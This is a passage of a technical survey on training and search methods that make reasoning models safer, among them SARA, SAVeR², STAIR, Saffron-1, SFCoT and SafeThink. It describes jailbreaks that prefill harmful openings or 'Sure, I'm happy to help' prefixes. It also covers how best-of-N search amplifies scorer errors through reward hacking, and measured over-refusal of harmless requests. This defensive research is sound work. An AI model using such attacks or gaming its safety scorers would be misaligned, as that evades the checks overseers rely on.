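A single guard score for the whole trace achieved nearly all of the reduction in mismatch without making answers less safe. The full reward improved DSAR by a further 0.9 points, or about three prompts out of 313. Sentence scores accounted for most of the gain in recognition. Rewarding early recognition alone made answers to ordinary prompts less safe, with only 87.4% judged safe compared with 98.8% under the answer-only reward. The case for SARA's sentence scores thus depends on how valuable visible recognition of harm is in itself.

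When the 8B model was trained with SARA without the misleading openings, its recognition of harm on ordinary prompts rose from 72.8% to 89.0%, compared with 75.2% for RECAP without them. But recognition under attack fell from 75.1% to 62.9%. Practice at recovering from misleading openings seems to have made the model less likely to recognise harm on ordinary prompts.

### SAVeR²: a checklist for the whole trace

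A single safety-aware sentence satisfies SARA's judge even if the model has overlooked other dangers. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues have GPT-4o grade the whole trace by the rubric described earlier, with half a point for covering every listed risk and half for containing nothing harmful. Suppose the list for the con-man request names the fraud, the elderly targets and the use of fiction as cover. A trace that covers two of the three gets no more for coverage than one that covers none, so within a group of attempts, the coverage score doesn't favor those that come closer to covering the full list.

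This is a process reward but not a step-level one, because the score doesn't locate the fault. It is one of four scores that SAVeR² adds together with equal weight:

- The reasoning score is the two-part rubric above.
- The harmlessness score is meant to cover both the trace and the answer, although the published grading prompt includes only the answer.
- The consistency score asks whether the answer follows from the trace, adds no important new information and takes the same position on safety.
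- The usefulness score rewards constructive advice alongside a refusal.

Because the rubric adds its scores, it penalizes a harmful trace only lightly. If the model lists every risk but also works out the scam in detail, it loses half a point out of a possible four. In SARA, by contrast, a low guard score for the trace would shrink the entire reasoning half of the reward.

Sun and colleagues first train the model to imitate 100 examples of structured safety reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they then discard the easiest tenth of the prompts and favour those of medium difficulty, because a group of equally good attempts at the same prompt gives no training signal. When they picked prompts at random, the reward never stabilised.

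They also train on mathematics, code and general questions, and prevent safety training from undoing this. If $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients for safety and for general reasoning, a negative product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ means that the two conflict. The method then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_s = (1,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(1,0)$. Leaving out this correction lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 93.1% to 90.6%.

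Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR² with GRPO using a single safety score. The benchmark, Beyond Safe Answers, gives separate marks for reasoning and answers:

| Training | 7B reasoning | 7B answers | 14B reasoning | 14B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 71.8% | 38.4% | 85.1% |
| GRPO, one safety score | 27.3% | 98.8% | 40.9% | 99.9% |
| SAVeR² | 77.9% | 98.9% | 76.3% | 99.8% |

Both methods made nearly all the answers safe, but only SAVeR² greatly improved the marks for reasoning. Three things limit this comparison. In one place, Sun and colleagues describe the single score as also covering the trace, so it may not be an outcome reward. SAVeR² also differs in data selection and gradient correction. The benchmark tests awareness of risk, which is close to what the rubric rewards. The effect also depends on the model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the reasoning mark was 30.6% with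 SAVeR² and 26.6% with plain GRPO.

Removing one score at a time gives better evidence about the rubric. These are results for the 7B model, where the combined mark covers both reasoning and answers:

| Scores used | Safe answers to WildJailbreak | Combined mark on Beyond Safe Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 98.4% | 78.0 |
| Without reasoning | 89.6% | 52.1 |
| Without consistency | 93.2% | 47.9 |
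| Without harmlessness | 66.4% | 46.1 |

The reasoning score improved both the reasoning and the safety of the answers, unlike the sentence scores in SARA, but it mattered less than the harmlessness score. The version without the reasoning score is not an answer-only baseline, because its consistency score still depends on the trace.

The checklist also seems to make grading more reliable. GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on 90% of the reasoning scores, with a kappa of 0.80, far above PRO-Step's figure for reasoning steps. Across all the scores, GPT-4o's grades differed from the human grades by an average of 0.10 with prepared guidelines and 0.16 without. The guidelines must be written before training, so the model earns no reward for noticing a risk they omit.

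### SafeGRPO: checking labels between the steps

For models that take images as well as text, *SafeGRPO* replaces the judge with labels that a program can check. The model describes the image, decides whether the image is safe, decides whether the text is safe, and then decides whether the two are safe together. It writes a "safe" or "unsafe" tag after each decision, sums up its reasoning and answers. The reward is

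$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

The first factor is 0 if a tag is missing or out of order. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the combined tag is wrong. Otherwise, it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two tags that is right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the combined tag is right and the model either refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

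Suppose a user sends a photo of a real fraud alert from a bank and asks for a new version with a different phone number. The correct tags might be safe for the image, safe for the text and unsafe for the two combined. If the model gets all three right and refuses, it earns 1. If it tags the text as unsafe but gets everything else right, it earns 0.875. If it tags everything correctly but writes the message anyway, it earns 0.5, which is more than the 0 it earns for refusing after getting the combined tag wrong.

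SafeGRPO combines the tags into one reward for the whole attempt, as SARA does with its sentences, even though the tags mark exactly where a judgement went wrong and would make it easy to credit each step individually. The program doesn't check the text between the tags, so the argument for a correct tag can be nonsense. It also detects refusals by keywords such as "cannot" and "unsafe", so a helpful answer warning that mixing two cleaning products is unsafe could count as a refusal and lose half the reward.

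The reference tags come from GPT-5, which rated the safety of about 3,000 pairs of images and instructions from 0 to 10. The team kept only pairs with clear ratings (0 to 3 or 7 to 10) and high confidence. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous requests, where a model most needs to learn good judgement.

After training, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters had an average safety score of 99.0 out of 100 across jailbreak tests, up from 89.3. On a test that pairs images and text that are harmless separately but dangerous together, its score rose from 86.5 to 94.3. The model refused 20% of harmless requests, down from 21%. When trained with a competing method that teaches it to imitate safety reasoning, the model scored 97.7 on the jailbreak tests but refused 64% of the harmless requests.

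Rewarding tags and behaviour together gave higher safety scores than rewarding either alone. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit over an outcome reward, because even the behaviour reward requires a correct combined tag. Comparing against a reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer, regardless of the tags, would have measured that benefit.

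## Using step scores to choose reasoning at answer time

Step scores can also make answers safer without further training. When a user sends a request, the model writes several possible steps or traces, a PRM scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Training the scorer

Zhang and colleagues built a PRM of this kind from STAIR's search trees. They took the Llama model from the third round, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on 70,000 pairs of traces from all three rounds. In a typical pair, two partial traces answer the same prompt $x$ and have the same number of steps, but one, $s^w$, has a clearly higher value in the tree than the other, $s^l$. The loss is

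$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, s^w) - r_\phi(x, s^l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the PRM's score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first trace is better, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. If the PRM scores the better trace 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, this probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If it gives the same scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.70.

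The two steps in each DPO pair had to continue the same partial trace, but the steps in these pairs only have to be at the same depth. This trains the PRM to compare steps that follow different beginnings, which a search requires. Zhang and colleagues also added pairs of complete traces so that the PRM could compare finished answers with different numbers of steps.

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the PRM learns to rank traces, but no particular score separates safe traces from unsafe ones. If all the candidates contain the con man's message, the program will still return one of them.

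### Best-of-N and beam search

In best-of-N, the model writes $N$ complete attempts, the PRM scores each one, and the program returns the attempt with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested their mathematics PRM this way.

Beam search uses the scores while the model is still reasoning. As *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes it, the model samples several next steps, the PRM scores them, and only the top few partial traces are kept for the next round. The beam width is the number of traces kept each round.

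Here is a small search on the con-man request with a width of 2, two new steps per trace and invented scores:

| Depth | Partial trace | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "The user wants a text message for a scene in his crime novel." | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | B: "This asks for a working fraud message, so I will decline." | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | A, then "The wording should be exact." | −0.8 | No |
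| 2 | A, then "The pensioner can read it without the wording being shown." | 2.1 | Yes |
| 2 | B, then "A short refusal is enough." | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | B, then "I will apologise and stop." | 0.9 | No |

The model then finishes the two surviving traces. If the safe scene scores 2.4 and the refusal 1.0, the user gets the scene. With a width of 1, the program would have dropped A at the first step and the user would have got a refusal. The example also depends on the PRM detecting the danger in "The wording should be exact".

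### STAIR's results

Beam search raised the Llama model's StrongReject score from 0.8798 to 0.9391, slightly above the 0.9359 that Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5. If the 626 responses were independent, the standard error of the 0.059 gain would be about 0.016 at most, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The AlpacaEval win rate, which measures helpfulness, also rose, by more than three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the PRM on Qwen or on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

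The compute comparison counts the reasoning steps the model generates, relative to a single attempt. Best-of-8 generates eight times as many steps as one attempt, and so does a beam of width 2 with four new steps per trace. This count leaves out the compute used by the process reward model, which is as large as the model generating the steps and has to read every candidate.

Best-of-N also improved StrongReject by about 0.06, although it scores only finished attempts. So in STAIR, scoring steps along the way had no clear advantage over scoring the finished trace. Li and colleagues also tried beam search on PRISM, with the model scoring its own steps, and reached a 90% safe rate on a set of hard multi-image prompts at eight times the usual budget.

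### The same model with a filter

Suppose a model answers the con-man request safely 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is safe is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

A perfect scorer would therefore select a safe answer 94% of the time. But the model still writes the scam text in 70% of its attempts, so anyone running it without the scorer will get that rate. STAIR's earlier gains came from training the model, whereas the further rise to 0.9391 came from using the model with search.

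Selection can also make a model seem to decide earlier than it does. If the PRM gives high scores to traces that refuse in the first sentence, the selected traces will have early decision points, even though the model writes such traces no more often than before. In beam search, the model continues from the steps the PRM scored highest, but its probabilities for what to write after any given step don't change. A test of whether training moved the safety decision must therefore use unselected traces.

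### Saffron-1: the cost of calling the scorer

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, included the scorer's computation in their measurements and viewed tree search less favourably. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write answers and the 1-billion-parameter guard model Llama Guard 3 as the PRM. Their attack supplies the first ten tokens of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of instructions, and the model continues from there.

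With about 90 TFLOP (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the attack succeeded around 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. Best-of-N calls the scorer once per attempt, while the other two call it throughout the search. Looking at more alternatives can make the answer safer, but each one requires another call, a tradeoff Qiu and colleagues call the exploration–efficiency dilemma. They add that safety questions have no fixed answer, so a search can't use majority voting as it can in mathematics.

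To show that more exploration makes matters worse, they divided the logarithm of a computing limit over the computation used by the attack success rate:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\log(\text{limit}/\text{TFLOP})}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

| Search | TFLOP | Attack success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 2 alternatives | 122.12 | 78.1% | 1.804 |
| Beam, 4 alternatives | 319.54 | 56.2% | 0.796 |
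| Tree search, no lookahead | 80.70 | 90.6% | 0.237 |
| Tree search, 2 steps of lookahead | 86.92 | 87.5% | 0.160 |

These efficiency scores are weak evidence because which search scores higher depends on the compute limit. Qiu and colleagues set it at 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for tree search. With limits ten times higher, the wider search would score higher in both comparisons (4.89 against 4.75 for beam search). The success rates are also multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 prompts, so the two tree searches may differ by a single prompt.

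The direct comparison with best-of-N doesn't depend on the limit and is more convincing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which combines a reward model with a separate model of harm, also reports that best-of-N performed best among the answer-time methods tested.

The objection is strongest when a search chooses one token at a time. Generating 32 tokens with eight candidates for each takes 256 calls to the scorer. A STAIR trace with five steps and eight candidates per step takes 40, though the scorer processes more text in each call.

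### Scoring many tokens in one call

Qiu and colleagues' solution is a multifurcation reward model (MRM). An ordinary PRM takes a partial text $s$ plus one candidate token $a$ and returns one score, $R(sa)$. The MRM takes only $s$ and predicts the scores for every possible next token at once. With two partial answers and four candidate tokens for each, a PRM needs eight calls and the MRM needs two.

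They trained the MRM to copy Llama Guard's scores. First, they ran Llama Guard on every opening portion of the conversations in an existing dataset, which produced 4 million token-level scores. The loss for each one is

$$\big(M_\theta(s)_a - R(sa)\big)^2$$

where $a$ is the token that actually came next in the conversation and $M_\theta(s)_a$ is the MRM's prediction for it. The other possible tokens get no label at that point, which avoids having to score them all. Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appear in the data, so their predictions are unreliable. The search gives them a score of minus infinity, which rules them out. It also considers only tokens that the language model itself finds fairly likely, to keep the text fluent, and reuses stored computation when several candidates share the same beginning.

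The main comparison gave every method the same average amount of computation as best-of-32:

| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to about 40%, while the strongest alternative needed 190. This supports the explanation based on compute, because Saffron-1 copies the same guard's scores and mainly reduces the compute needed to produce them. Still, 33.6% of attacks succeeded on HEx-PHI even when the search kept 64 partial answers.

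The tests covered only one language model, one kind of attack and answers of at most 32 tokens. A model can refuse in its first 32 tokens and then comply. Llama 3 doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, so the scores apply to parts of the answer rather than to reasoning about it. Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded. If it was Llama Guard, the search was optimising the same score used to evaluate it.

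They use a few examples to argue that the answers stay readable and helpful, but they don't report how often the search refuses harmless requests. In one example, the attack starts a plan for hitting somebody with a car, and the model continues with "1: Never." They also note that an MRM works only with language models that divide text into tokens the same way, and that the method protects only models whose weights are private, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the search.

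### SFCoT: rewriting or stopping a thought

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, check a single trace thought by thought and intervene when one looks unsafe. Each thought $t_i$ gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safe:

$$S(t_i) = 0.3\,S_{\text{lex}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{sem}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{policy}}$$

The first part checks for sensitive words and patterns. In the second, a small model assesses the thought's meaning, and the third scores the thought in the context of the whole trace. The reasoning continues if the total is high, and the program cuts it off if the total is below a threshold. If the total is in between, the program writes several paraphrases of the thought and scores them too. When their scores vary widely, it rewrites the thought, on the assumption that a safe statement should stay safe when reworded. If repeated interventions fail, the user gets a warning or another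 fallback response.

SFCoT's weights are a weakness for requests like the con man's, where the danger lies in the context. Suppose the step "Crime readers dislike vagueness, so the wording should be exact" scores 1 for its words, 0.9 for its meaning and 0.2 for its place in the trace, for a total of 0.79. The later step, which explains how the scam works and concludes that the wording should be left out, might score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.52. SFCoT could then interrupt the later step, which would have prevented the scam, after passing the one that leads to it.

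Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 195 jailbreak prompts:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.97% |
| Filter on the final answer | 45.13% |
| SFCoT without the paraphrase check | 18.46% |
| SFCoT without rewriting | 13.85% |
| Full SFCoT | 12.31% |

SFCoT cut the number of successful attacks from 115 to 24, while the answer filter cut it to 88. The filter may not use the same three scores, so checking the reasoning may not account for all of the difference. Running SFCoT's own scorer on the final answer alone would show how much comes from checking the reasoning. Rewriting thoughts instead of cutting them off prevented only three more attacks, but it raised a judge's rating of answer quality from 2.1 to 4.6 out of 5.

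Pan and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The best available evidence is accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, which fell from 76.89% to 69.84% on MMLU (general knowledge), from 89.84% to 82.67% on GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and from 69.80% to 63.28% on MBPP (programming). They suggest that accuracy fell partly because some benchmark prompts contain safety risks, which SFCoT rewrites or filters. That is hard to believe of GSM8K. If the interventions caused the whole fall on GSM8K, they made the model fail about one in twelve of the problems it could otherwise solve. This estimate doesn't include false alarms that left the answer correct.

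Unlike best-of-N, SFCoT changes the text that the model reasons from, so a rewrite may change the model's decision. But the decision depends on the outside program, and without that program the model would still write the original thought. SafeThink, covered in the next section, also intervenes during the reasoning.

### How a search finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer with rare errors can do well on a few attempts and badly on many. Take the model that writes a safe answer 30% of the time, and suppose the PRM ranks safe answers above unsafe ones except that it gives 2% of the unsafe ones the highest score of all. The user then gets an unsafe answer if any attempt triggers this error or if every attempt is unsafe:

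| Attempts | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 32 | 36% |
| 100 | 76% |

Generating more attempts helps up to a point, because at least one of them is likely to be safe. After that, more attempts mostly increase the chance that the PRM scores an unsafe one highest, and choosing from 100 attempts gives worse results than generating only one.

Real reward models show this pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the quality of best-of-N answers rises and then falls as $N$ increases, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when $N$ is large. STAIR's results were still improving at the budgets Zhang and colleagues tried, but eight attempts may be too few to reach the decline.

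Beam search can make such errors early and then build on them. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show in theory that partial solutions that cannot succeed become more likely to get a falsely high score as the reasoning gets longer. The search then keeps them and drops good alternatives. Joo and Klabjan instead choose steps that remain good choices under the worst plausible scoring errors, which keeps more alternatives in the search. This method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings, all in mathematics.

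In safety, the answers that fool the scorer may also be the most helpful ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) warns that when a safety classifier lets some harmful answers through, choosing the answer with the highest reward can amplify the classifier's errors. STAIR's PRM could have this problem because it learned from the model's own ratings, in which a complete scam text gets the highest possible reward if the model mistakes it for safe. If the PRM has learned that mistake, a search that finds both the scam text and the safe scene will return the scam text.

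## Whether the safety decision moves earlier

SARA rewards a model for recognising harm early in its reasoning trace. The model could respond by deciding earlier, or by mentioning harm earlier without changing when it decides. To tell which has happened, researchers have to measure separately when the trace first mentions the risk, when the model reaches its decision, and when an internal signal first predicts the answer.

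*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for safer reasoning models, includes a trace whose text doesn't show when the model decided to decline. The user wants to do something bad to a classmate without hurting her badly. In the 19-sentence trace, the model calls the actions harmful in the third sentence, rules out any idea that could cause harm in the eighth, and plans to decline in the fifteenth. It then declines in its answer. The model may have decided to decline before writing anything, or it may have been open to suggesting a mild prank until the eighth sentence.

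### How to date each event

To find the first mention of risk, a judge checks the sentences in order and records the first one that meets its criterion. SARA's judge requires a sentence to act on the risk as well as mention it, so it might skip the third sentence of that trace and pass the eighth. A researcher who wants the first mention needs a judge that doesn't require the sentence to act on the risk.

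Dating the decision requires forced answers. The researcher cuts the trace after step $t$, inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and samples several answers. A judge sorts these into full help, partial help and refusal. If $q_t$ is the share that fall in the same category as the answer the model gave when left alone, the decision point is

$$t^* = \min\{t : q_u \ge 0.8 \text{ for every } u \ge t\}$$

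The condition on later steps excludes a model that moves towards refusal, then away from it, then back. The 0.8 threshold is a choice, and a stricter one gives a later decision point.

The internal signal comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the hidden state after step $t$, then tests it on requests not used in training. The signal begins at the first step where the probe does clearly better than chance.

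A probe may detect the topic of a request rather than the model's decision to refuse it. If a model refuses every request about fraud and answers every request about cooking, a probe that detects the topic will predict the outcome perfectly, even if the model hasn't decided yet. A better test uses many attempts at the same request, some of which end in refusal and some in help. These attempts share one hidden state before the first step, so a probe at that point can at best predict how often the model will refuse, and any further accuracy at later steps has to come from the reasoning.

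A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, hidden states may be a better guide to the model's state than its written reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which internal representations were more reliable.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before training, a model reasons about the con-man request like this:

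1. The user wants a text message for a scene in his crime novel.
2. The message has to be convincing enough to fool a pensioner.
3. A message like that would work outside the novel too, so I will decline.

The researcher forces answers after each step and counts refusals. Two kinds of training might follow. Both add "This request could cause harm" to step 1, but only one changes when the model decides. With invented refusal rates, the results are:

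| Model | Risk first named | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Step 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Step 3 |
| Training moves the decision | Step 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Step 1 |
| Training changes only the wording | Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Step 3 |

SARA's reward could rise by the same amount in both cases if the new sentence also mentions declining. The forced answers distinguish the cases after step 1, when the second model refuses 85% of the time and the third only 20%, although both have just written that the request could cause harm. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the second model's decision point would be step 2, which is still earlier than before.

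With twenty forced answers per step, the standard error of a rate near 0.35 is about 0.11. That is small enough to clearly detect the rise from 0.20 to 0.85, but the difference between 0.20 and 0.35 could be chance.

Averaging refusal rates over many requests can hide whether the model has made a decision. If the mean refusal rate after step 2 is 0.35 across 100 requests, the model might be undecided on all of them, or it might have already decided to refuse 35 and answer 65. Researchers should therefore find the decision point in each trace before averaging.

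Safety can also improve greatly without the decision moving earlier. A model misled by the story about the novel may decide to help at step 1 and never reconsider. If training changes that decision to a refusal, the model is safer, but the decision still comes at step 1. Many successful jailbreaks may work by causing this kind of early decision to help.

### Why ordinary rollouts cannot replace forced answers

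Rollouts are a poor substitute for making the model answer early, even though methods such as STAIR already produce them in bulk. A rollout from step 1 lets the model write the remaining steps before it answers, so it includes any decision the model makes later. In the example, the untrained model refuses only 20% of the time when it has to answer after step 1. About 90% of rollouts from step 1 would end in a refusal, because most of them go on to something like step 3.

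This is a mathematical necessity. Let $v_t$ be the refusal rate of rollouts from a partial trace of $t$ steps. Averaged over the traces that the model itself writes,

$$\mathbb{E}[v_1] = \mathbb{E}[v_2] = \dots = P(\text{refusal})$$

The average is the same at every step and equals the final refusal rate, so it doesn't show when the decision is made. It also rises whenever final safety improves. Suppose training only adds a last-minute check, which changes the forced rates from 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.90. The refusal rate of rollouts from step 1 then rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though the decision comes no earlier.

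Rollout rates for individual traces are more informative. If half the possible first steps always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to help, the first step determines the outcome. If every first step leads to refusal half the time, the outcome is still open. But these rates show when the text makes the outcome predictable, which can be well before the model would give that answer if stopped and made to answer. They also work poorly for very safe models. When a model refuses 95% of the time overall, most of its rates are near 0.95 from the start, so its decision appears immediate.

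### Problems with forcing an answer

Models learn from complete traces, so a trace cut off after one sentence is an unusual input. The model's answer may depend on how it handles the interruption as well as on what it had decided by that point.

Two findings suggest that the effect can be large. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, on adversarial questions from a benchmark called AttaQ. On questions about deception, it scored 0.90 for safety without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Hu and colleagues also cite the SafeChain study, in which forcing models to shorten their traces made their answers less harmful. The forced refusal rate can therefore start high and fall as the model reasons toward helping. An early forced refusal then doesn't mean the model has made a lasting decision, which is another reason to check the later steps.

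Hu and colleagues describe cases in which models that were interrupted and told to answer directly resumed reasoning. A forced answer that begins with three more sentences of analysis is a short rollout, and the researcher should count it separately.

Training can also change how a model responds to interrupted traces. SARA and its answer-only baseline, RECAP, both train on misleading openings, so their forced answers should be fairly comparable with each other but less comparable with the original model's.

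Two checks would show how far to trust the method. Answers forced after the complete trace should match the model's normal answers. The researcher can also compare ending the trace with the marker alone and ending it with a short sentence such as "I have thought about this enough." If changing the ending shifts the decision point by two sentences, a one-sentence difference between models means little.

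### What STAIR's examples show

Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates and scores for STAIR but do not measure when its models decide. The closest evidence is three traces that they publish, all from the final model under jailbreaks:

- A user wants code for a social media bot that takes controversial positions, supposedly for a debate class. The trace has one step. It lists three concerns and concludes that helping would be unsafe.
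- Another user poses as a film-maker and asks how to make deepfakes of public figures. The first step raises privacy and consent and plans to work out whether to help. The second ends with the decision to refuse.
- In the third, a philosophy professor wants a lecture arguing that an unnamed global problem should not be a crime. The first step calls the request sensitive, and the second declines.

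The first example has only one step, so the decision comes in the first step. But that step contains several sentences, and the decision is in the last one.

In the other two traces, the model mentions risk one step before it states a decision. We can't tell from this whether it was undecided in between. If it had been forced to answer when it wrote that it would consider whether to help with the deepfakes, it might already have refused every time.

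The early mentions of risk also cannot be credited to step-level training, because GPT-4o's instructions for the warm-up traces already suggested identifying risks during the opening problem analysis. Comparing the warmed-up model with the final one on the same jailbreaks would show what the later training added, but the published traces come only from the final model.

STAIR also complicates the idea that earlier is better, because it is meant to delay the safety decision compared with a chat model that has no trace. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse by instinct in their first few words, and that jailbreaks succeed by getting past those words. All three of their jailbreaks tell the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help." STAIR puts an analysis before the answer so that the model doesn't have to decide at the first word.

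### SARA's hidden-state analysis

Zhou and colleagues looked inside three models: R1-Llama 8B, R1-Qwen 14B and gpt-oss-20B. They wanted to know whether the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests more clearly when they begin to reason or when they begin to answer. For each request, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning and at the last token before the answer. They then compared pairs of requests by cosine similarity,

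$$\cos(h_a,h_b) = \frac{h_a\cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They sampled 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and formed 500 mixed pairs, plus pairs of the same kind for reference. In the deeper layers of all three models, the similarity between harmful and harmless requests was much lower at the start of the answer.

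For a second analysis, they took the final layer's hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests and reduced them to two dimensions. The distances between the centres of the two groups were:

| Model | Start of reasoning | Start of answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 18.63 | 49.61 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 8.48 | 59.11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 15.22 | 64.06 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better when answering than when reasoning. They suggest this is because standard training rewards only safe answers.

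However, the model did no reasoning between the two measurements. The state at the start of the answer came from placing the answer marker directly after the marker that opens the reasoning, so the model skipped its trace. The comparison is therefore between being about to reason and being about to answer, with the same information, rather than between an early and a late point in a trace.

On this reading, the result suggests that a model that has to answer without writing any reasoning steps already separates harmful from harmless requests. This fits another finding in the survey by Hu and colleagues, that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason.

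The separation at the start of reasoning may also be weak because the deeper layers mostly prepare the next token. At the start of an answer, that token might be "Sorry" for a harmful request and "Here" for a harmless one, while at the start of a reasoning trace it might be "Okay" for both. The hidden states could then look similar even if they encode that one request is harmful. A probe trained at the start of reasoning would test this, because it can find a difference that is small compared with everything else the hidden states contain.

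A model can also separate requests without having decided how to respond to them. Before training, R1-Qwen 14B gave safe answers to only 61% of the harmful StrongReject requests, even though its groups were 59.11 apart at the start of the answer, farther than R1-Llama's. To find a signal of the decision, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to compare harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered.

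Answer-only rewards are also a doubtful explanation. The two R1 models learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, not from rewards on their own answers, and R1's own safety reward covered its reasoning as well as its answers.

Zhou and colleagues report this analysis only for the original models, not for models trained with SARA or RECAP. It can motivate SARA's reward, but it can't show what the reward changed, including the timing of the safety decision.

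The SARA paper claims that SARA encourages earlier recognition of harmful intent, citing a larger share of traces with a safety-aware sentence and one example. In the example, a user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the attacker starts the model's reasoning with a harmful plan. The SARA model follows the plan briefly, then calls it illegal and turns to refusing. The RECAP model keeps planning, then refuses in its answer. The SARA model clearly recognises the harm sooner in its written reasoning, but both models refuse, and both might also have refused if forced to answer right after the attacker's opening.

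The share of traces with recognition doesn't show where in a trace the recognition first appears. Training with SARA requires the position $k^*$ of the first recognition sentence in every harmful attempt, and the same judge also reads the test traces sentence by sentence. Zhou and colleagues could therefore report the average position before and after training with almost no extra work. This would show when the model states its recognition, but not when it makes the decision behind that statement.

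In many of RECAP's attempts, the text of the trace cannot show when the model decided to answer safely. Under attack, RECAP's 8B model gave safe answers 99.4% of the time but wrote a safety-aware sentence in only 57.8% of its traces, so in at least 41.6% of attempts it answered safely without stating a reason to refuse in the trace. Only forced answers or probes could show when it decided in those cases.

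### SafeThink: changing the first few steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that early steps matter. Its method, SafeThink, works at answer time on models that read images and text. A safety reward model scores the partial trace after each proposed step, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score falls below 0, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model write a replacement.

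Ghosal and colleagues tested how long this had to continue by allowing it only in the first $m$ steps and varying $m$. They tested three models, each on a different set of jailbreaks. Attack success fell steeply within the first three steps, and often within two, then levelled off. With SafeThink, the success rate of attacks on LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.33% to 5.74% on one benchmark, and on R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65% on another. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%.

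The team compared short corrections that GPT-4 suggested for unsafe traces. "Wait, think again" didn't bring the scores above the threshold, but phrases containing "safely" did, so the correction had to mention safety.

Another test suggests that these models went wrong very early. Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 alternative next steps without the inserted phrase and kept the one with the highest safety score. On average, even the best of 20 stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two samples were enough to cross it. Under attack, the models apparently had almost no chance of continuing safely without the phrase. If so, the useful change would be to make a different decision at the early point where they went wrong.

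These results don't show that a reward can move the decision point, because SafeThink involves no reward training and the same model reasons as before without it. The experiment also can't locate the decision precisely, because the steps where intervention is allowed always start from the first. The levelling-off after three steps is partly a result of the design, since once the trace is safe again, its scores stay above the threshold and the program rarely needs to intervene again.

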